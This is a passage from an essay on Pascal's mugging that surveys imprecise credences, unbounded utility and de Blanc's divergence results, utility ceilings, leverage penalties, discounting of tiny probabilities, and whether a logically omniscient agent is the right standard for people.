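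The refusal becomes harder to defend once the mugger promises a specific number of days, such as 10¹⁸. If Pascal's credence in that promise can be anything from just above zero to 10⁻¹⁶, the expected gain from paying can be anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 99. Pascal can't apply expected utility theory without a single figure, so he must add another rule. If he judged each option by the worst figure in its range, he would keep his wallet. But if the mugger instead threatened to take away 10¹⁸ happy days, the worst figure for refusing would be a loss of 100 days, and Pascal would have to pay under the same rule. A more permissive rule would let him choose any option that is best on at least one credence in his range. He could then refuse both the promise and the threat, but he could also ignore any true warning for which he had declined to set a lower limit on his credence.

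*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes a real warning given without precise odds. In January 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, fearing that the seals on its booster rockets would fail. NASA launched it the next day, and all seven people on board died. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough probabilities based on expert judgment are unavoidable in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's managers could have declined to put a number on the danger, but they would still have had to decide whether to launch.

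### Arguments that sound convincing

A listener may have no particular objection to the mugger's figures and still think she is too easily persuaded. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends this attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind when he read other unorthodox historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should accept what professors of archaeology believe.

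Alexander reasons that if a false argument is as likely to convince him as a true one, being convinced is no evidence for the conclusion, so he should keep the credence he had before. He applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in subjects he knows little about, and elsewhere he usually trusts his own judgment. He mentions that the people he knows can't refute Pascal's mugging but don't live by it either.

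Yudkowsky gives a related reason for suspicion. In a comment quoted in *Why the standard EV Maximization technique is a problem*, he says that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge benefit tends to shut down debate. If someone seems to want the debate to stop, we can expect further discussion to go against them. The mugger does press Pascal to hand over the wallet that night, before anyone else can look at the reasoning.

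But keeping her old credence may not help the listener. If she already gave the mugger's story a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ before he began to argue, that is enough to make his offer worth 100 days. His argument only applied expected utility theory to what she already believed, so to refuse she has to distrust the theory. She has some grounds for distrust, because she has seen the theory work for ordinary bets but has never been able to test it on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. However, if she gives the theory even a small chance of being right, and weighs that chance by the stakes the theory assigns, she will still end up paying. Her distrust protects her only if she sets the theory aside altogether for offers like this one.

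This policy is less likely than a noise floor to suppress true warnings from people with a good record. Alexander defers to experts, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* also recommends relying on the expertise of those who raise the alarm when the probability is tiny, though its main concern is AI, where it considers the claimed probabilities of disaster far from tiny. Boisjoly knew the rocket's seals well, whereas the mugger offers only his word that he has the powers he claims.

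The policy fails when the experts are wrong or the person giving the warning has no standing. Alexander praises doctors for waiting until a treatment has passed many studies, since many medical findings turn out to be false. He accepts that this delays sound new treatments for patients who could have benefited from them, and he is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments in this way. He thinks these people are more likely to fall for Velikovsky or become terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

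## Would a logically omniscient agent pay, and is it the right standard for people?

A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from its credences and values, so it can't have made a mistake in calculating the figure of 100 happy days. Unlike a person, it has no reason to distrust its own reasoning. The objection from limited reasoning is that people shouldn't be blamed for falling short of such an agent, which assumes that the agent would pay the mugger. People who refuse need no excuse if the agent would refuse too, and even if it would pay, we still need a reason to think that people should.

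### An agent that has heard it all before

The ideal agent in this debate is logically omniscient and usually also starts with a complete list of hypotheses, as the Solomonoff reasoner does, so the mugger can't present it with a new possibility. He can only give it the evidence that a man in an alley has made this speech, and the agent already knows how much that evidence should change its credences.

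If the agent's scale of value has no upper limit, enormous stakes were therefore affecting its choices before the mugger spoke. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* gives an example without magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the local brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes 10⁻¹⁵ for both. If humanity survived for a billion years with a constant population of a billion, about 10¹⁶ people could still be born. The pint would then save ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out anyway, and divides the figure by 100. That leaves a tenth of a life,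 or 2,000 days if a life has 20,000 (the dialogue says 200), so he buys the pint.

The stranger then tells Pascal that he could be in this position without a mugger. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might run over an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has fierce orange branding, which might make a future leader who shops there more aggressive. Like opposite claims about the mugger's powers, the two risks are unlikely to cancel exactly, so the remaining difference determines where he should buy his groceries.

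Pascal can't finish this comparison, because he could go on inventing such stories forever. An agent that knew all the consequences of its credences would know the result, if there is one.

### Sums that never settle

The expected utility of paying is a sum over everything that might happen, and some infinite sums have no value. In 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, for example, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that an agent with an unbounded utility function can face this problem with every new act it considers.

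In de Blanc's model, the agent chooses an act and the world returns an outcome. The agent's hypotheses include every rule connecting acts with outcomes that a computer program could follow and that fits what the agent has seen so far. It gives each of these rules a positive credence. The credences may shrink as the programs get longer, but only so fast, because there has to be a formula that a computer can work out and that gives a positive minimum for each. The agent's scale of value has no limit, and a similar computable formula has to confirm this. The expected utility of an act is then

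the sum, over all the rules, of (credence in the rule) × (utility of the outcome the rule gives for that act)

The proof starts by numbering all programs. Let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints, leaving out those that never finish. B grows so fast that no computable formula can stay above it. Suppose a computable formula F were always larger than B. Then a program could compute its own number, *p*, and print F(*p*). Since this program is one of the first *p*, B(*p*) must be at least F(*p*), which contradicts the assumption.

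De Blanc next turns programs that print numbers into hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed and predicts that the new act will lead to an outcome worth at least as much as the number its program prints. The utilities in this series grow as fast as B, and the credences can't shrink fast enough to offset that growth because they have a computable minimum. Infinitely many terms, each a credence multiplied by a utility, are therefore at least 1 (or at most −1, if the outcome is bad), so the sum does not converge.

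The 3^^^^3 lives that Yudkowsky's mugger threatens are only one term in the sum, and infinitely many later terms are each at least one unit of value in size. The agent can't conclude that it should pay, because the expected utility of refusing is a sum of the same kind of terms. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and has to compare whole policies. If the agent's scale of value has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, and if the scale has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. If paying and refusing both have infinite expected utility, the agent has no more reason to pay than to refuse.

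Better reasoning would not help. De Blanc doesn't require the agent's credences to be computable, so the result applies even to a logically omniscient agent, which would know that the sum is undefined.

The 2009 version of the result depends on the assumption that the agent cares only about its own perceptions. De Blanc compares this to caring about how one's family appears and not about the family. He also mentions leaving out some computable hypotheses, but thinks the simplest remedy may be to limit utility.

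A limit on utility makes every expected utility finite, but there may still be no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an agent may know that it should act eventually but that acting one step later is always better. Suppose a mugger will accept the wallet on any day, and that for an agent that lives forever, paying on day *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* and never paying is worth nothing. No value exceeds 1, but paying a day later is always better, so no day is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

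### A ceiling on value

For a single offer, a ceiling does give a verdict. Let the agent's utility for *x* happy days be

*x* ÷ (1 + *x* ÷ 10¹⁰)

For small numbers of days this is almost exactly *x*, and it never reaches 10¹⁰ however large *x* becomes. With Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's promises are worth very little:

| Happy days promised | Utility if the promise is kept | Expected utility |
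|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | just under 10¹⁰ | just under 10⁻⁶ |
| Any finite number | less than 10¹⁰ | less than 10⁻⁶ |

The wallet is worth one unit and the mugger's offer has an expected utility of at most a millionth of a unit, so the agent, calculating perfectly, refuses. It would also refuse if he promised 3^^^^3 days. But a ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee refusal. If the ceiling were 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁰, the promise of 10¹⁸ days would have an expected utility of about 99, and the agent would pay.

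A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post about the mugging, worried that a ceiling would distort ordinary choices. Someone near the ceiling might rather cure a million cancer patients and get a dollar than cure a million and one. Another reader answered that this can't happen if we add up all the good in an outcome first and then squeeze the total under the ceiling, as the formula above does. This keeps the ranking of outcomes the same and changes only the agent's choices between gambles.

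There is also a more principled argument for a ceiling on utility. Kosonen (2022) notes in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require one. One of these axioms, Continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y because its chance of X is so small. Let X be a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of *utility*, which is possible only if utility has no limit. Let Y be a pleasant holiday and Z an ordinary week. The game has infinite expected utility, and so does any gamble with some chance of playing it, however small. No gamble between the game and the ordinary week is therefore worse than the holiday, which violates Continuity.

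Someone who wants utility to be unlimited can reply that the axioms should cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which leaves out the St. Petersburg game. But an agent that obeys the axioms without this restriction has an upper limit on its utility, though the axioms don't determine how high it is. The textbook ideal of rationality therefore doesn't support the mugger as clearly as he claims.

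### What the ceiling costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks favorable. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

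There are only three possible views of these swaps. On a *timid* theory, one of them is a mistake, because a tiny fall in probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. On a *reckless* theory, every swap is wise, and so is the whole series. On the third view, which Beckstead and Thomas don't favour, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

An agent with a ceiling is timid. With the formula above, it would make 11 swaps and stop with a 98.9% chance of 100 billion happy years. That seems a good place to stop, but it means the agent turns down a trillion years because the chance is 0.1% lower, and it would turn down any larger number on the same terms.

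Beckstead and Thomas give an example where timidity is harder to accept. A raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone proposes changing it so that 99 out of every 100 winning cases save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. The next change multiplies the lives saved in the 99 cases by ten again and saves one fewer person in the other. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and nobody is saved otherwise. A timid theory that ranks the original raffle at least as high as the final one implies that at least one of these changes was not an improvement, although each change saves one fewer person in an unlikely case and ten times as many people in a case 99 times more likely.

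A ceiling can also make an agent's choices depend on distant events. Suppose an agent cares about the total number of good lives in the universe, with a ceiling worth a trillion of them and the same kind of formula as before. If distant galaxies already contain 100 trillion good lives, an extra life here counts for only about a ten-thousandth as much as it would if they were empty. Suppose the agent thinks the galaxies are equally likely to be full or empty, and must choose between a plan that saves ten people only if they are empty and one that saves 1,000 only if they are full. By the agent's own values, the first plan is about 100 times better, even though neither plan affects the galaxies. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that people who refuse to trade a modest certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one must let their choices depend on remote events that they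 can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. He considers this and the other consequences of refusing worse than accepting the trade, and has since defended the argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

These arguments are strongest for an agent that cares about everyone. Bostrom's Pascal wants happy days for himself, and it is less strange if another quadrillion of them matter less to him once he has had a great many. That reply doesn't cover Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens other people. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a limit on how *bad* things can get, since another year of misery seems just as bad after a million such years as after one. Kosonen adds that an agent that sums people's welfare and then applies a ceiling will sometimes choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

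However, the reckless theory doesn't clearly imply that an agent should pay the mugger. According to Beckstead and Thomas, it leads to an obsession with infinity, because any chance of an infinite reward will seem better than any guaranteed finite reward. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that a reckless agent should always be looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Such an agent would disregard the 10¹⁸ happy days and hand over the wallet only if that gave it a better chance of an infinite reward than keeping it. The mugger hasn't claimed that it would.

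### Penalising claims of vast influence

An agent can also place no upper limit on value but let its credence in an offer fall as fast as the stakes rise, as the warier Pascal tried to do in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. One reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* favours this approach but admits that the strongest reason for it may be that expected utilities would otherwise diverge.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in reply to Yudkowsky. If 3^^^^3 people exist and their lives all depend on one person's decision, nearly everyone in that world is a potential victim and hardly anyone is the person deciding. Someone who considers how likely she is to be in that special position should therefore divide her credence by roughly the number of people at stake. Suppose she would give the mugger's story a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ without this penalty. For a threat to N people,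 the expected number of lives she saves by paying is

10⁻¹⁶ × (1/N) × N = 10⁻¹⁶

The number of people cancels, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it.

A penalty of this kind also avoids de Blanc's result if the agent applies it to every hypothesis on top of the usual penalty for complexity. Each term in the sum is then no larger than the complexity penalty alone, and those penalties add up to a finite total. De Blanc's assumption that credences have a computable minimum no longer holds. Computing the minimum for a hypothesis would require calculating how much is at stake in it, which might mean running a program that never finishes.

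Hanson's reasoning doesn't apply directly to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. To extend it, we would have to count days as well as people, and say that a man with 10¹⁸ days ahead of him is unlikely to find himself on the day he decides whether to have them.

The penalty is also hard to overcome with evidence. Suppose it lowers the credence in some claim to 10⁻³⁰. A commenter on the same forum post reckons that at least one of the world's ten billion people must be having experiences cut off from reality, so nobody can put the chance that she is that person below about one in ten billion. If so, nothing she sees can raise the odds of the claim by much more than a factor of ten billion, and she would still give it a credence of only about 10⁻²⁰ after watching the mugger open a door to another dimension. Someone whose choice really did decide the fate of many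 lives could never come to believe it. Logic doesn't settle whether that is a fault in the penalty or a sensible attitude to miracles, because credences with and without the penalty can both obey the rules of probability.

### Ignoring the smallest chances

An ideal agent might instead ignore tiny probabilities when making decisions. As Beckstead and Thomas report, Bradley Monton defended this policy in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicholas Bernoulli. It goes further than the noise floor, which was a response to people's inability to judge small probabilities, because even a logically omniscient agent with exact credences could adopt it.

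*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* uses a long-run argument for ignoring tiny probabilities. Taking bets with a good expected value usually works because the wins and losses average out over many bets. But if someone accepted one offer a second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ probability of winning, she would have a 99.9999999998% chance of never winning. The post therefore suggests ignoring the probability of an event if it is expected to happen less than once in all the chances a person will have in her life. Readers objected that this rule would also mean not wearing a seat belt, and that a disaster expected every 79.99 years would dominate the life of someone who expected to live to 80, while one expected every 80.01 years wouldn't matter to her. Kosonen argues that long-run reasoning can't show that everybody should *always* maximise expected utility, because in cases like the mugging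 the policy most likely to turn out best is to refuse.

The simplest version of discounting fails when outcomes are described in detail. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a prize of between zero and one year of happy life, its exact length chosen at random. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so the agent would have to ignore them all. They suggest a repaired version that ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties. If each slice is one in a billion, the mugger's promise falls into the top slice and the agent keeps its wallet.

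This version has odd results of its own when choices come one after another. Suppose the slice is one in 1,000, and compare two prizes:

- a 1-in-500 chance of £1 million
- £1 for certain

The agent prefers the first, because half of the winning chance remains after the cut, and that half is worth about £1,000. Now suppose it gets its prize only if a ball drawn from an urn is red, which has a probability of one in ten. Before the draw, the chance of the million is 1 in 5,000, which falls entirely within the top slice, so the agent prefers the pound and will pay a penny to change to it. If the ball is red, it will pay another penny to change back, and so will have paid two pence to end up with the prize it started with. If the ball isn't red, it will have paid a penny to change a prize it doesn't get.

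Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Kosonen considers this type a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities. The agent could resolve not to change back after the draw, but it would then have a pound when it could have had something it values far more. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of discounting either recommends some gambles as wild as the ones it was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help.

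None of these disputes is about whether the agent has reasoned far enough. Two logically omniscient agents could agree on every proof and every observation and still treat the mugger differently. An agent with a ceiling of 10¹⁰ refuses, while one with a ceiling of 10²⁰ pays. De Blanc's agent has no ranking of the two acts. So the objection is wrong that a person who refuses must have missed something a perfect reasoner would have seen. She may have missed something if she shares the values and credences of Bostrom's Pascal, but many people do not.

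### Should the ideal agent know all of logic?

If a person does share Pascal's values and credences, it still matters whether a logically omniscient agent is the right ideal. Declan Smithies defended this ideal in 2015. As Pettigrew summarises his view, we should believe whatever we have reason to believe, and a logical truth is itself a reason to believe it. An ordinary fact, such as a coin having landed heads, doesn't by itself give someone who hasn't looked a reason to believe it. Smithies concludes that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the world.

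The argument is weakest where it moves from a claim's being true to everyone's having a reason to believe it. A student seeing Peirce's law for the first time could work out from the formula that it is true. It is less clear that she has a reason to believe it before she does so, and someone who thinks she doesn't will see no difference here between the formula and the coin.

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion without this step. He weighs the expected gain from reasoning against what the agent gives up by doing it, and an agent that can reason instantly and effortlessly gives up nothing. Looking at coins or questioning muggers still takes time, so even this agent needn't gather all the evidence it could.

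Good's theorem alone wouldn't require the agent to work out every logical truth, because many would never change a decision. Pettigrew therefore adds a version of the theorem about accuracy. An agent that gives each possible trillionth digit of pi a credence of 1/10 has an inaccuracy of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1², or 0.9, whichever digit is right. After computing the digit, its inaccuracy is zero. The agent can expect this improvement even if it will never bet on pi, so it should compute the digit if it cares at all about accuracy and the computation uses no resources. A person has to decide how much effort the extra accuracy is worth, which for most digits of pi is none.

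Under this argument, only a very unusual agent is required to be logically omniscient. Even unlimited time and memory would not be enough, because Church and Turing's proof implies that the agent would have to know things no computer could work out. On this view, people have no separate duty to be like this agent. The same rule applies to both, but it requires less of people because reasoning uses up their limited time and memory.

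An ideal that nobody can reach might still be useful as a measure. A delivery company may never find the shortest route between 50 addresses, but if it knew that the shortest was 100 miles long, it could say that a driver who covered 120 had driven 20 miles too many, though it wouldn't follow that she had done anything wrong. Carr objects that, in theories of limited rationality, convention determines which limits excuse an agent. This is a point in favour of the ideal as a measure, since an agent without limits needs no excuses. But to judge the driver, we need to know what she could have found out and how much time and effort that would have taken, which Thorstad and Pettigrew try to take into account in different ways.

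### From the ideal agent to the person

Even if we accept logical omniscience as an ideal, it doesn't follow that people should do whatever a logically omniscient agent would do. People should check their arithmetic, for example, though a logically omniscient agent never does. Such an agent is also certain of the trillionth digit of pi. A person who copied that certainty by guessing a digit and becoming certain of it would have an inaccuracy of 0 if she was right and 2 if she was wrong. With one chance in ten of being right, her average inaccuracy would be 1.8, twice what it would be if she spread her credence evenly over the ten digits.

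She might hope to do better by moving only part of the way towards the ideal. This works in some cases. Take the woman with a credence of 0.6 that tomorrow will be wet and windy and 0.4 that it will be wet. The nearest credences that obey the rules of probability are 0.5 and 0.5, so suppose she goes halfway, to 0.55 and 0.45:

| Tomorrow's weather | Inaccuracy of 0.6 and 0.4 | Inaccuracy of 0.55 and 0.45 | Inaccuracy of 0.5 and 0.5 |
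|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and windy | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| Wet but calm | 0.72 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Dry | 0.52 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

She is now more accurate whatever the weather, and the bookmaker's guaranteed winnings from her have fallen from £1.80 to 80p. If we measure inaccuracy by squared gaps, the same thing happens whenever someone moves all her credences together, in a straight line, towards the nearest ones that obey the rules.

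People usually correct one belief at a time, though, and that can leave them worse off. Suppose someone gives each possible value of the trillionth digit a credence of 1/10, then proves that the digit isn't 7. She lowers her credence in 7 to zero, as the ideal agent would, but forgets to raise the other nine. This makes her credences slightly more accurate, but they now add up to only 0.9. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can therefore pay her £1.01 for a bet on each of the nine remaining digits, with each bet paying £10 if its digit is correct. He spends £9.09 in total and is certain to collect £10. Before the proof, nobody who knew only what she knew could have guaranteed a profit at her expense.

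Doing the mugger's multiplication can make a person more like the ideal agent in one respect while leading her to act differently from it. Suppose the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, and an agent that had weighed every rival story and every opposite claim would give him a credence of 10⁻²⁰. That agent would expect 0.01 days and keep its wallet. A person who never multiplies keeps hers too. If she starts multiplying as the ideal agent does but still relies on a rough guess of 10⁻¹⁶, she will expect 100 days and hand over the wallet.

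The same could happen to Balfour's Pascal on his way to the shops. If he thinks of the envoy but not the orange packaging, he will drive to the other shop to save humanity. An ideal agent would consider both stories along with all the others, and might well go to the nearer shop.
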